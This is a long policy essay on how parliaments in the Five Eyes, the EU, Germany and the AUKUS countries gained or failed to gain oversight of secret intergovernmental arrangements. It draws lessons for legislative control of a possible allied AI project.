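The Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) oversees parts of the Cabinet Office, yet the Cabinet Office controls the committee's staff and budget. The ISC (2025) argued that an overseer should not "sit within, and be beholden to, an organisation which it oversees". In May 2025 its chair, Lord Beamish, publicly warned of an "oversight crisis" (The Record, *British intelligence facing 'oversight crisis' from government interference*).

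The figures in the Intelligence and Security Committee's *ISC Annual Report 2023–2025 Press Notice* (2025) support the complaint. The committee's office had been allowed about 15 full-time staff since 2013, under an agreed limit, but the Cabinet Office cut this to nine for 2024–25 and cut the budget to £1.425 million. Meanwhile, the organisations it oversees were spending £3 billion a year more than in 2014. The committee also did not exist between the dissolution of Parliament in May 2024 and December of that year. The committee said these problems had at times left it unable to perform its legal functions.

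Relations have improved since then. In July 2025 the committee met a prime minister for the first time in more than ten years, and it later won a temporary increase in staff. Lord Beamish told the House of Lords in February 2026 that talks on moving the staff out of the Cabinet Office were under way (Parallel Parliament, *Lord Mandelson*, 2026). In April a minister confirmed that the Cabinet Office had agreed to more money and that officials were still discussing other arrangements with the committee (Parallel Parliament, *Intelligence and Security Committee*, 2026). Earlier that month the same minister defended the existing arrangements when asked about giving the ISC power to summon witnesses and punish misleading evidence (Parallel Parliament).

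The Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) has more people and money, but by April it had gained neither its independence nor the new powers. The government still needs the committee. In November 2026 Little, the Cabinet Office's most senior official, told Lord Beamish that the ISC would review any national security redactions to a new batch of government papers on Lord Mandelson, the former ambassador to Washington (Little, 2026).

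### How the five members' overseers compare

All five countries have a committee cleared to see classified material, or something close to one. Each also has expert overseers, usually a former judge or an inspector with permanent staff. Their powers differ more from country to country than one might expect from the alliance's talk of shared values.

| Country | Legislators' body | Main powers and limits | Expert overseers |
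|---|---|---|---|
| United States | House and Senate intelligence committees | Can issue subpoenas and shape budgets; agencies must keep them "fully and currently informed" | Inspectors general, whom the president can dismiss |
| United Kingdom | Intelligence and Security Committee | Can examine some past operations; ministers can withhold sensitive information | Investigatory Powers Commissioner |
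| Canada | National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians | Can review operations; ministers can withhold some secrets, including allies' | National Security and Intelligence Review Agency |
| Australia | Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security | Reviews spending and administration, but not particular operations | Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security |
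| New Zealand | Intelligence and Security Committee | The prime minister chairs it; it may not inquire into operationally sensitive matters | Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security |

Only the American legislative committees have anything close to a veto, because they help decide what their agencies may spend. The United States also supplies the most intelligence, so much of what the alliance shares goes from the country with the strongest committees to countries with weaker ones. Committee members in those countries may need American permission to read it.

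In the smaller member countries, expert overseers are often better placed than politicians to examine intelligence from allies. Canada's review agency has a legal right to everything the intelligence services hold, including allies' files, except cabinet secrets. Australian law bars the parliamentary committee from seeing information from foreign governments unless they consent, but the Inspector-General can compel evidence and enter an agency's premises. These powers give the smaller members some real oversight, but the overseers are unelected and can't withhold an agency's budget.

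### What the courts added

Judges have forced the release of information that the ISC could not get. Binyam Mohamed, an Ethiopian who lived in Britain, alleged that his captors had tortured him in American custody and that British officers had been complicit. In 2007 the ISC could confirm only part of his story, because SIS had not given it full evidence. His lawyers then went to court, and in 2010 the Court of Appeal published seven paragraphs, based on American intelligence, about how his captors had treated him.

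The Intelligence and Security Committee described this as a clear breach of originator control that seriously damaged relations with Washington. The British government repaired relations by promising to change the law. The Justice and Security Act 2013 stopped courts from ordering this kind of disclosure of intelligence material and allowed closed hearings in civil cases. Parliament's vote gave the change democratic approval, but the pressure for it came partly from the US government, which British voters had not elected.

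In 2013, Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked many secret files. Campaigners then feared that GCHQ was getting Britons' communications from the NSA without the warrants it needed to collect them itself. The ISC investigated and found a proper warrant in every case where GCHQ had asked the Americans for information.

Liberty, Privacy International and other groups took the matter to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints against the agencies. During the case the government disclosed a summary of its internal rules, which allowed an agency to request raw intercepted material without a British warrant only in exceptional circumstances, with a minister's personal approval and without deliberately circumventing British law. In December 2014 the tribunal held that the arrangements were lawful now that the public knew the outline of the rules. In February 2015 it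 ruled that the arrangements had been unlawful until the disclosure, because people could not have known what safeguards applied. It was the tribunal's first ruling against the agencies since its creation in 2000.

In this case, a court enforced second-order publicity. The ISC and the tribunal reached different answers because the ISC had examined whether GCHQ followed its procedures, while the tribunal examined whether the public could know what those procedures were. The remedy can reasonably be seen as limited, since a few paragraphs of disclosure made an unlawful system lawful and GCHQ did not have to change what it collected. But campaigners and MPs could now argue about a rule they had not known existed.

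The European Court of Human Rights considered the same issues in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* in May 2021. It found that Britain's bulk interception had violated the right to privacy, partly because no independent body approved it in advance. But by twelve votes to five it upheld the rules for requesting intercepted material from foreign agencies, which the government had by then published in a code. The court could judge only Britain's part in the exchange, since the United States is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights.

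### Attempts to join up the overseers

The Five Eyes agencies work together across borders, and since 2016 their overseers have also had a shared forum, the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council. Inspectors, commissioners and review agencies from the five countries meet there to compare methods and discuss where they might cooperate. Membership does not give an overseer the right to see another country's files, and parliamentary committees are not members because the council is expressly non-political.

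From 2015, the review bodies of Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland ran parallel investigations into how their own countries' intelligence services exchanged data on suspected foreign fighters. They agreed on the subject and compared approaches, but secrecy law prevented them from showing one another their classified results. Even when the services of two participating countries had exchanged a file, the two review bodies could not discuss it. In a joint statement in 2018, the five bodies warned of a gap in oversight and argued that there was little reason to keep data secret between them once their services had shared it.

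Born and colleagues propose that overseers should not count as third parties. On this view, an ally that sends a file to GCHQ has sent it to the British state, which includes the people who check GCHQ's work. GCHQ doesn't ask Washington's permission before showing the file to its own lawyers, and a cleared overseer would have the same standing. This would remove the third step in the Leeds example. It would not let a British overseer see the NSA's side of the exchange, so it would work best alongside the cooperation that the five European bodies wanted.

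The agencies reply that allies would share less. An SIS officer told Britain's inquiry into the Iraq war that a partner service is itself a source, and that compromising its reports damages the trust that sharing depends on. The ISC also expects that partners would withhold intelligence after a breach, or even the appearance of one. Germany's constitutional court gave weight to a similar fear in 2016, when it let the government withhold NSA search terms from a parliamentary inquiry.

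The fear that allies will share less is reasonable, but the evidence for it mostly concerns publication. The Mohamed judgment put American secrets into an open court ruling, whereas Born and colleagues' proposal would let a few more cleared people read the files without publishing anything. Several expert overseers already have a legal right to read allied files, and the sharing has continued. The Snowden case also suggests that trust is less fragile than feared. His leak from the NSA did far more damage to British intelligence than the seven paragraphs in the Mohamed judgment could have done to American intelligence, yet the ISC heard of no significant breakdown between GCHQ and the NSA.

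The agencies could answer that nobody can count the files an ally decides not to send. That is true, and it makes their claim hard to test. A government that gets half of its defence intelligence from one ally has good reason not to try. It would have been in a stronger position if it had secured its overseers' access before it depended on the files. Unlike the officers who signed UKUSA, the founders of an allied AI project would have overseers to protect, and could write those overseers' access into the first agreement.

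## Three disputes over what European parliaments may know and refuse

Britain's overseers mostly asked for papers about partnerships that officials had already agreed, but some other European legislators could use a vote to bargain. Between 2010 and 2016, the European Parliament and the Bundestag, Germany's elected chamber, fought three disputes over confidential arrangements with other governments. The European Parliament got the United States to renegotiate an agreement on bank data, but then could no longer see how it worked. The Bundestag gained firm control over the euro rescue funds, but it never saw a list of American search terms.

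One explanation is that a parliament gets information when it can refuse something its government needs. This fits the outcomes quite well, but the disputes also differed in subject matter and in whose secrets were involved.

### The bank-data agreement

SWIFT, a Belgian company, carries the messages that banks use to order international payments. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury secretly began collecting some of these messages to trace terrorists' money. It called this the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program. SWIFT later stopped storing intra-European messages in the United States, so the US government needed an agreement with the European Union to keep receiving them.

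The member governments approved a nine-month interim agreement on 30 November 2009. Greens/EFA, the Green group in the European Parliament, pointed out that this was one day before the Lisbon Treaty gave Parliament a say over such agreements. The agreement applied provisionally from 1 February 2010, before Parliament had voted, but it still needed Parliament's consent.

Members of the European Parliament rejected the SWIFT agreement with the USA on 11 February by 378 votes to 196, with 31 abstentions. According to the Parliament's *EU/USA agreement* (2010), this left the agreement without legal effect, although the governments had already signed it. A motion to postpone the vote failed by only 305 votes to 290, according to Statewatch's *European Parliament votes down SWIFT agreement with the USA*. Members objected that the deal did too little for privacy, took more data than it needed and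 gave Europe too little in return. They also repeated an earlier demand that they and all national parliaments get full access to the negotiating documents.

Five months later, on 8 July, Parliament approved a changed text by 484 votes to 109, with 12 abstentions. Finextra's *MEPs nod through Swift data sharing deal* lists the main gains. Europol, the EU's police agency, would check that each American request was justified. An EU representative in the United States would monitor how the Treasury used the data. The EU would also start work on its own system so that it would no longer have to send data in bulk.

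The campaign group EDRi complained in *SWIFT agreement adopted by the European Parliament* that members had retreated from their February position on privacy. The complaint seems fair, since the bulk transfers continued and the European Commission decided in 2013 not to propose the European system. But the February vote had brought the United States back to negotiations, which years of critical resolutions had not done.

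### What members could not see afterwards

Europol's check was weaker than it sounded. The agency approves the Treasury's requests but, as the European Ombudsman noted in a speech, has no access to the data the Treasury receives. It also benefits from the programme, because the Treasury shares leads with it.

Europol had its own inspectors, a Joint Supervisory Body drawn from the member states' data protection authorities. The European Citizen (2012), a blog on EU politics, summarised their first report on the agreement. The inspectors found that the American requests were too abstract to verify properly. American officials had also given Europol some information orally, which left the inspectors nothing to review.

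The inspectors returned in November 2011 and finished a second report the following March. They gave Parliament a summary that left out secret information, but not the whole report. A member of Parliament then asked for the full text under the rules on public access to documents, as any citizen could. Europol refused, and in June 2013 she complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU bodies.

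Emily O'Reilly, who took over as Ombudsman later that year, had a legal right to inspect the report and a legal duty to keep it confidential. Europol was willing to show it to her but first had to ask the US Treasury, which refused, even though one EU body had written the report about another. The American authorities complained that the inspectors had written a classified report without their knowledge and then circulated a public summary. O'Reilly took the matter to the American ambassador without success. She closed the case in September 2014 without having read the report.

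The American veto came from a document called the "technical modalities", which the Commission negotiated with Washington immediately after the agreement took effect. It forbids Europol to share information from the Treasury with anyone, including member states, without the Treasury's written consent. The Commission never submitted the document to Parliament or the member governments for approval. The European Ombudsman accepted that the Commission might have acted legally, but wrote that how it adopted the document reflected "a democratic deficit at the level of the EU".

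The Commission defended the veto in January 2015 by saying that the report contained classified American data, according to EUobserver. Sophie in 't Veld, a Dutch member of Parliament, had told EUobserver that the report contained no intelligence at all, and the public can't tell which of them was right.

In October 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks, Parliament called for the agreement's suspension, but the Commission declined. After its initial five-year term, the agreement renews automatically each year unless one side gives notice, so Parliament never gets another vote on it.

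### Nine members for urgent and secret decisions

The euro crisis gave the Bundestag a stronger position because German money was at stake. In 2010 the euro countries founded the European Financial Stability Facility, a company that borrowed using their guarantees and lent to governments in financial trouble. By October 2011 Germany had agreed to guarantee up to €211 billion. Under German law, the government's representative could vote for a rescue only after the Bundestag had approved it.

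The Bundestag then made a large exception to its own rule. In urgent or confidential cases, nine members of its budget committee would decide in place of the whole chamber. The law presumed a case was urgent or confidential whenever the fund acted to stop the crisis from spreading. The Bundestag elected the nine on 26 October. Two other members of the Bundestag challenged the panel in the Federal Constitutional Court, which suspended it the next day.

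In its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 28 February 2012* (2012), the Federal Constitutional Court unanimously struck down most of the panel's powers. It reasoned from the equality of members of parliament, because the panel's powers excluded 611 of the 620 members from decisions that could burden the budget for years. A parliament may exclude members in this way only to protect something else of constitutional rank, such as its own ability to function, and only as far as necessary.

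The judges were not convinced by the argument from urgency. Nine people are easier to gather than 620, but the nine had no substitutes, so a few absences could have left them unable to decide. The full budget committee had 41 members with substitutes and needed only 21 present. The fund's measures also required so much preparation that saving a few hours in Berlin would hardly have mattered.

The court accepted the argument from secrecy for only one measure, buying a country's bonds from investors on the open market. The Bundestag's ordinary rules already require every member to protect classified papers or face prosecution, and the court thought this enough when only the contents of a decision are secret. It is not enough when the measure would fail if outsiders knew that the Bundestag was discussing it. The finance minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, persuaded the judges that this was true of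 the bond purchases, presumably because traders would act on the news first. Bank rescues did not need the same secrecy, because the fund would lend for them only after two failed attempts to raise the money elsewhere, which would normally be public knowledge.

Even for bond purchases, the government must tell the whole Bundestag, without being asked, what the panel decided as soon as the reason for secrecy ends. The panel must also reflect the strength of the parties. The nine-member panel did not, because the smaller governing party had one seat too many. In the Bundestag debate on a revised law, a supporter said that nearly all decisions on new rescues would return to the full chamber.

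Governments planning an allied AI project would find this standard hard to meet. They could plausibly argue that a model's test results must stay secret, but it would be much harder to show that a vote on whether to release the model must be secret too.

### How German law binds the vote in the European Stability Mechanism

In 2012 the euro countries created a permanent fund, the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), with capital of €700 billion. Members vote in proportion to their share of the capital, and Germany's share was 27.1%. Some decisions need a simple majority and others need 80% of the votes cast, which the other members could not reach without Germany. Loans to a country in trouble normally need the agreement of every member that takes part in the vote.

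In June 2012, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld a complaint by the Greens that the government had not kept the Bundestag properly informed about the European Stability Mechanism, according to the court's press release *Successful applications in Organstreit proceedings* (2012).

The treaty also made the ESM's archives inviolable, gave its officials legal immunity for their work and bound everyone who served it to professional secrecy. Each country's finance minister sits on the ESM's Board of Governors, so these rules, read literally, might have stopped the German minister from telling the Bundestag what the board was doing.

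More than 11,000 citizens and the Left party's parliamentary group asked the Federal Constitutional Court to stop Germany from ratifying. On 12 September the court refused, but it set two conditions (*2 BvR 1390/12*, 2012). Germany had to ensure, in a form binding under international law, that its liability could not rise above €190 billion without its representative's consent. It also had to ensure that the secrecy rules did not prevent "comprehensive information" of both chambers of its parliament.

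The other governments had little choice, because the treaty could take effect only once countries holding 90% of the capital had ratified it. On 27 September all 17 members declared that the secrecy rules did not stop them from informing national parliaments, and Germany ratified the same day. The declaration met a condition that German judges had set for the Bundestag, but it also protected the other members' parliaments, including those of Malta and Finland.

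A separate German law, the ESM Financing Act, ties the minister's vote to the Bundestag. Suppose a euro country asks for a loan:

1. The German government puts the proposal to the full Bundestag before the ESM's board votes.
2. If the Bundestag approves, the German representative may vote for the loan or abstain.
3. If the Bundestag rejects the loan, or has not voted at all, the representative must attend the meeting and vote against it.

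The duty to attend is clever because unanimity counts only the members who take part, so Germany could not block the loan by staying away or abstaining. The law forbids both unless the Bundestag has approved, so the loan fails if the Bundestag does nothing. In most parliaments, by contrast, a government can proceed with a foreign commitment if no one objects.

Lesser matters go to the budget committee, and here too the representative must vote no if the committee takes no decision. These include any new ESM rule or interpretation on professional secrecy. German legislators therefore have second-order publicity with a veto, because they vote in advance on what their own minister may have to keep from them.

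The arrangement has gaps. The ESM's directors can demand more of the promised capital by simple majority when losses have reduced its funds, and Germany alone cannot block the demand. The court accepted this because the Bundestag would already have approved the loans most likely to cause losses.

It also depends on Germany's size. When the Commission and the European Central Bank declare an emergency, members can approve a loan with 85% of the votes instead of unanimously, and only Germany, France and Italy are large enough to block one alone. Even if Slovakia adopted the same law as Germany, its minister could not block a loan alone in such an emergency.

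A member of an allied AI project could also copy the German law, but it might have the opposite effect from the one its parliament wanted. The ESM cannot lend until its board votes, whereas a training run continues until somebody stops it. If the project's board voted on a pause, a representative without instructions would have to vote against it. For the law to work as it does in Germany, the founders would have to make permission to train expire regularly, so that continuing required a new vote.

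### The search terms German intelligence used for the NSA

The German dispute over intelligence began with Snowden's leaks. The Federal Intelligence Service (BND) had searched internet traffic using terms the American NSA supplied, such as phone numbers and email addresses. In 2013 newspapers reported that these searches had affected Germans and EU offices. The Bundestag set up a committee of inquiry in March 2014, which asked for the list of terms.

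The government handed over many papers but not the list. It had asked Washington for consent, as originator control required, and Washington had replied that the committee counted as a third party. The government instead proposed that one trusted expert read the list and report to the committee. The committee accepted, and Kurt Graulich, a former federal judge, did so in 2015.

Members could set Graulich's questions but could not check his answers. His report covered the types of search term, how many the BND had rejected and the kinds of target, which included EU institutions and members of European governments. It did not name individual targets. Peters (2015), in *Der Sonderermittler zum NSA-Untersuchungsausschuss*, had already objected to the government's plan to appoint the expert itself and decide what he could pass on. The committee did make the appointment, but Peters also argued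 that a majority cannot waive the right to see evidence on behalf of a minority that wants to exercise it.

That minority, the Greens and the Left, went to the Federal Constitutional Court, which decided the case without an oral hearing for reasons of secrecy. In its *Order of 13 October 2016* (2016), published that November, the court weighed the committee's right to evidence against the government's ability to do its job.

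The committee's case looked strong. Its right to evidence covered the list, and the expert had not satisfied that right because he was not working as the committee's assistant. A promise to the United States could not override the right, since international agreements rank below the German constitution. The judges also accepted that intelligence cooperation creates a special need for oversight, because foreign officials help to determine what the German services know.

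But the constitution also protects the government's capacity to act, including its capacity to protect the population with the help of foreign services. Courts review a government's forecasts about foreign relations only lightly. The government had argued plausibly that handing over the list would damage cooperation, because the Americans had already taken some steps and announced further consequences.

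The judges put the government's interest first partly because the committee had received the cooperation agreements, written evidence from the BND and Graulich's report, so they saw no area free of all oversight. They thought the names of the targets were "more a matter of general and political interest" than essential to the inquiry.

The likely consequences of breaking the promise to Washington could limit the committee's right, although the promise itself could not. Graulich's report was no replacement for the list, but it still helped the government to withhold it. The Associated Press' *Top German court rejects lawmakers' request for NSA targets* (2016) reported that a separate request for the list, from the panel that reviews German wiretaps, had also failed, on technical grounds.

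von Achenbach and Nešković (2016), in *Selektoren-Urteil des BVerfG*, made the most serious criticism. The government can conclude secrecy agreements with foreign services without asking the Bundestag. If those agreements then justify withholding evidence, the government can decide for itself how much oversight it will face. They also objected that the court required no proof that the cooperation was essential, and that it overruled the committee on what the committee needed to know.

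Peters had foreseen part of this problem. When an American threat to end cooperation creates a German national interest, a German constitutional right depends on how a foreign government behaves. She suggested that judges at least ask whether the threat was credible, since the Americans might need German help too. The court described the two countries' services as mutually dependent but treated this as a reason to protect the partnership rather than to doubt the threat.

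Verfassungsblog's *Selektoren-Beschluss des BVerfG* (2016) replied to the critics that people who want stronger control of intelligence should win a majority for it. The critics could answer that a committee of inquiry exists largely so that a minority can investigate what the majority would rather leave alone. Still, ordinary legislation can strengthen oversight considerably. In May 2020 the court ruled in another case that independent bodies must oversee the BND's foreign surveillance, and that the third party rule must not obstruct them. The Bundestag then created a permanent council to do this, though its members are not legislators.

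### Does the power to refuse explain the outcomes?

The bank-data agreement offers the best comparison because the parliament, the ally and the programme stayed the same. The United States accepted new safeguards while Parliament could still refuse, but after Parliament consented, the Treasury would not let even an ombudsman read one report in confidence. The comparison is imperfect because members wanted better terms in 2010 and a classified document later, and an ally may find it easier to grant better terms than to share a classified document.

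In Germany the connection was more direct, because the Bundestag must vote on each ESM loan and cannot do so sensibly without information. Secrecy therefore threatened a decision that the constitution reserves for parliament. The NSA inquiry was examining past conduct and no vote depended on the list, which made it easier for the judges to treat the names as interesting but not essential.

The power to refuse is not enough if the majority does not want to use it. The Bundestag controlled Germany's vote in the rescue fund and handed much of that control to nine members without resisting. A court restored it after two backbenchers sued. In 2015 a majority that wanted the search terms could have used the BND's budget to press for them, but most members belonged to the governing parties, and the committee accepted having Graulich inspect the terms instead. Members of the European Parliament do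 not have to keep a government in office, which probably made it easier for them to defy 27 governments in February 2010.

Subject matter explains some of the difference between the German cases, because German judges guard the Bundestag's control of the budget closely and defer to ministers on foreign intelligence. But the European Parliament won concessions on the bank-data agreement even though it concerned counter-terrorism, and the court allowed almost complete secrecy for bond purchases, which were about money. Subject matter is also hard to separate from the power to refuse, because constitutions tend to give parliaments votes on money and treaties but few on intelligence.

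The outcomes fit better with who owned the information. The Bundestag got the information held by the ESM, which Germany partly owned. Legislators did not get the search terms or the Treasury's requests, which came from the United States. Yet ownership depended partly on what officials had agreed. European inspectors wrote the report that O'Reilly could not read, and the Americans could withhold it only because the Commission had given them a veto over any Treasury information in it. The ESM holds sensitive information about its members' finances, but all 17 governments agreed that parliaments could be told.

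The difference lay in when governments settled the secrecy rules. The ESM's members clarified theirs while German ratification was still pending, so they would have lost the fund if they had refused. The Commission agreed the technical modalities after Parliament had given its consent and had nothing left to withhold. Three disputes are not many, but they suggest that a parliament should see the secrecy rules of an allied AI project before it approves the project, and should keep a vote on later changes to them. This would work best for a country that the project could not start without, since the partners could leave a smaller one out.

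## AUKUS, Pax Silica and the parliaments of their members

The European Parliament could reject the bank-data agreement because the agreement was binding and needed its consent. Governments that want to avoid such a vote can often choose a different legal form. AUKUS, a defence pact between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, rests partly on treaties, which legislators in all three countries could examine. Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on the supply chains behind AI, creates no legal duties, so governments could sign it without asking their parliaments.

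### How AUKUS became a commitment

Scott Morrison, Boris Johnson and Joe Biden announced AUKUS on 15 September 2021. Its Pillar I would give Australia nuclear-powered submarines, and Pillar II would develop other military technology, including AI.

No legislature had debated the plan. The three leaders had discussed it in June at the G7 summit in Cornwall, but Morrison told the leaders of Australia's Labor opposition only about a day before the announcement, and they agreed to support it. American officials had reportedly wanted to be sure of Labor's backing because the submarines would take decades to build. If so, Labor may have been able to block the plan, but it had only about a day to decide, with an election due within months. France learned only hours before the announcement that it had lost its contract to supply Australia with conventional submarines.

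The announcement was a statement by three leaders and had no legal force, but Australia relied on it when it dropped the French contract. When the first AUKUS treaty reached the Australian parliament that November, rejecting it would have left the country with no replacement submarines on order.

That treaty let Britain and the United States share information about naval reactors with Australia. A second agreement, signed in August 2024, replaced it and also covered nuclear material and equipment. Australia promised to indemnify its partners against nuclear risks, and any of the three countries can leave with a year's notice. The second agreement took effect in January 2025, according to the Australian Submarine Agency's *Treaty brings SSN-AUKUS a step closer* (2025).

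Britain and Australia signed a third treaty at Geelong on 26 July 2025. The Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 2 Nuclear Powered Submarine Partnership and Collaboration Agreement* records a witness telling legislators that the 2024 agreement only permits transfers, whereas the Geelong Treaty obliges the two countries to transfer what they reasonably need to build a new class of submarine.

The same witness explained that the 2024 agreement had to be a treaty because the US Atomic Energy Act forbids such transfers without one, and Britain's 1958 agreement with Washington places a similar duty on London. Congress's old rules about atomic secrets therefore still require the allies to put part of their bargain, though not all of it, in a public, binding text. Biden's letter sending the 2024 agreement to Congress mentioned an accompanying non-binding understanding with further political commitments.

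### What legislators could do with the treaties

British ministers negotiate and sign treaties without Parliament. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 then gives Parliament a chance to object before ratification:

1. A minister lays the treaty before both Houses with a memorandum explaining it.
2. Each House has 21 sitting days to vote against ratification. If neither does, the government may ratify without any vote or debate.
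3. If the Commons votes against, the minister must explain why the government still wants to ratify, and another 21 sitting days begin. The Commons can repeat this, so in theory it can block a treaty for ever.
4. If only the Lords votes against, the minister's explanation is enough, and the government may ratify.

Neither House can amend the text. The period for objections is counted in sitting days, which exclude recesses, so it can last for some time. Ministers can extend it, or bypass the procedure in exceptional cases. UK Parliament's *Work package for Agreement, done at Paris on 13 November 2025* describes a recent example, a change to the security rules of OCCAR, a European arms procurement body. Ministers laid the agreement before Parliament on 19 October 2026, and the period for objections ended on 25 November.

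The Commons has never voted against a treaty under the Act. The Lords voted in January 2024 to delay a treaty on sending asylum seekers to Rwanda, and the government ratified it three months later. The Geelong Treaty met no such resistance. Ministers laid it before Parliament on 1 September 2025, according to UK Parliament's *Nuclear-Powered Submarine Partnership and Collaboration Agreement* (2025), and by February 2026 the government had published it in its series of treaties in force.

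Australian ministers can also ratify without a vote unless a treaty requires a change in domestic law. Since 1996 they have normally tabled treaties in advance, usually 20 sitting days for major ones. They attach a national interest analysis, which covers the treaty's obligations, its financial effects and the government's consultations, according to Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 1*. The Joint Standing Committee on Treaties then takes evidence and makes a recommendation, which the government may ignore.

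On 29 October 2025 the Australian Parliament's treaties committee recommended ratifying the Geelong Treaty (Parliament of Australia's *Treaties Committee recommends ratification of AUKUS-UK agreement and two defence treaties* (2025)). Its hearings have some value even when the result is predictable, because officials must explain in public what a treaty does. But the committee examines only the treaty before it, and the government had already decided to buy nuclear submarines.

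Congress had the strongest position. The 2021 and 2024 agreements went through the same 60-day procedure as the recent amendment to the 1958 agreement, so opponents would have needed a joint resolution to stop them. The submarines, however, needed an Act of Congress, which American law requires before a president can transfer large modern warships to another country. Congress passed it in December 2023 as part of its annual defence bill. Its main provisions authorised the sale of up to three submarines, let the United States accept Australian money for its submarine industry, and made it possible to require fewer export licences (Nicastro, 2024, *AUKUS Pillar 2 (Advanced Capabilities)*).

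The law also requires the president to certify, 270 days before each transfer, that it will not weaken American undersea forces. Australia is meanwhile paying to improve American shipyards and expects its first second-hand submarine around 2032. A future president could refuse to transfer the submarine, and Australian voters could remove only the ministers who had trusted the promise.

### Reviews that voters could not read

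In 2024 Britain's new Labour government asked Sir Stephen Lovegrove, a former national security adviser, to review AUKUS. He delivered a classified report just before Christmas. The Commons Defence Committee, which was running its own inquiry into AUKUS, still had not seen the report when he appeared before it in November 2025. He told the committee that he and his colleagues had sent a redacted version to Australian and American officials (House of Commons Defence Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). The chair asked him to tell the government that the committee should surely have access too.

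The committee finished its inquiry in April 2026 and called the government's failure to publish a version of its review "deeply disappointing", UK Defence Journal reported. A month later a minister confirmed that the government would not publish one. The minister said publication would expose what American and Australian contributors had said in confidence (Cabinet Office, *AUKUS*, 2026), and added that the other two governments had also kept their reviews private.

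This resembles originator control but goes further, because a British official had written the report for a British prime minister. The government could presumably have cut the allied contributions. Lovegrove had told the committee he would be "very happy" to see a public version. He had also already described his main findings to think tanks in three capitals, which makes the lack of a published text less serious, although MPs could ask only about the findings he chose to mention.

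According to a summary in Beyond the Vote's *8th Report* (2026), the Defence Committee thought the strategy behind AUKUS was sound, wanted the prime minister to push harder, and asked the Ministry of Defence to help MPs explain the benefits to their constituents. The old Joint Committee on Atomic Energy also tended to press officials to do more, but the Defence Committee has none of its powers.

Australia's parliament tried to improve oversight on 4 March 2026 by creating a Joint Committee on Defence, which can receive classified information, subject to safeguards for the secrets of "our international partners" (Australian Department of Defence's *Parliament passes legislation to establish Defence committee* (2026)). It first met on 12 May, more than four and a half years after the AUKUS announcement. The Greens objected that the prime minister would have an effective veto over its membership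 and that only the two main parties would get seats (Australian Greens' *Labor and Liberals create a secret AUKUS committee to hide hard truths* (2026)). If the Greens are right about the seats, the legislators best able to examine the pact's secrets will all come from parties that support it.

Critics outside parliament ran their own inquiry, led by Peter Garrett, a former Labor minister, and Admiral Chris Barrie, a former chief of the defence force. They held hearings around the country and received more than 1,000 submissions. Their report called for an end to the submarine plan, which the government expects to cost up to A$368 billion, and for independent reviews by parliament and the auditor general (The Guardian's *Aukus is ‘worst, riskiest and most costly’ Australian defence decision ever*). AUKUS Public Inquiry's *Australians deserve the truth about AUKUS* (2026) claims that the deal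 has had "zero" parliamentary scrutiny, which is too strong given the treaties committee's work.

In *Australia needs serious discussion on AUKUS. This inquiry didn't deliver it*, Parker (2026) agreed with some of the inquiry's recommendations, such as writing a national security strategy, but found others tangential or even concerning. Critics of AUKUS dominated the inquiry, which could not compel officials to attend or hand over documents. A parliamentary inquiry with those powers would have been harder to dismiss.

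### The technology strand has no treaty of its own

The three governments appear to have published no treaty covering Pillar II as a whole. Pillar II began with the leaders' 2021 statement, and defence departments have since carried it out through working groups and smaller deals. One of these deals is a "project arrangement" for testing hypersonic vehicles, which a senior official mentions in the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS (Advanced Capabilities) Webinar* (2026). Such arrangements usually sit under wider memoranda between defence departments, and legislatures do not normally approve them individually.

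One reason for the difference is that no law like the Atomic Energy Act covers military AI. Export controls were the main legal obstacle to sharing it, and legislators did vote to ease them. Congress allowed exemptions for Britain and Australia in the 2023 defence bill, and Australia changed its own law in 2024. Those votes made it easier to move technology between the three countries but did not settle what they should build with it.

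The AUKUS partners have already built some AI together. In July 2025 they ran AI on an Australian patrol aircraft for the first time, to process data from all three countries' sonar buoys during a submarine hunt. They also put jointly developed models on robotic systems to show how the systems could disrupt an amphibious landing. Nothing suggests these were frontier models. Still, three democracies are jointly developing AI for war, and each country's legislature would struggle to identify the decision that started this work.

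The official, David Nockels, who leads Australia's work on Pillar II, said that much of it is classified. Its funding is also hard to isolate, because Australia pays for Pillar II through its ordinary defence investment programme and, Nockels said, contracts would rarely be for Pillar II alone. He gave the sensible reason that innovation programmes often fail when they are not connected to the part of the armed forces that will use the result. But a senator who wanted to vote against joint military AI could not find a single item to strike out. In Washington, Nicastro notes, Congress has funded research programmes focused on Pillar II, so its members can at least see some of the spending.

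Even the list of Pillar II priorities has been secret. Lovegrove told MPs in November 2025 that officials had narrowed it to about four proposed areas, but he could not name them because he thought they were classified. In May 2026 ministers announced the first large project, which will equip underwater drones for surveillance and attack, among other uses, with deliveries from 2027. By then the governments had agreed on what to build and had begun settling the equipment list.

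### What Pax Silica's signatories agreed to

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is a short statement of shared aims. Its signatories "encourage" partnerships in technologies from minerals and computer chips to frontier AI models, "seek" trusted data networks and "intend" to strengthen cooperation on security. Its most demanding passages are about protecting sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control" and acting together against unfair trade practices. It sets out no budget, voting rule or procedure for leaving.

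Seven countries signed Pax Silica when it launched in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). A separate AI statement had 35, and some countries signed only that one. Estonia, for example, signed the AI statement in June but joined Pax Silica only as an observer (Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Minister Tsahkna*, 2026).

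The AI statement is more political. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports that signatories promised "pro-innovation" regulation and agreed to explore exporting AI systems together. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes it as a commitment to growth over strict regulation. How strictly to regulate AI is normally a matter for legislation, so a minister who signs the statement has taken a side before parliament considers a bill. Parliament can still pass a strict law, but the minister can argue against it by citing the promise made to other governments.

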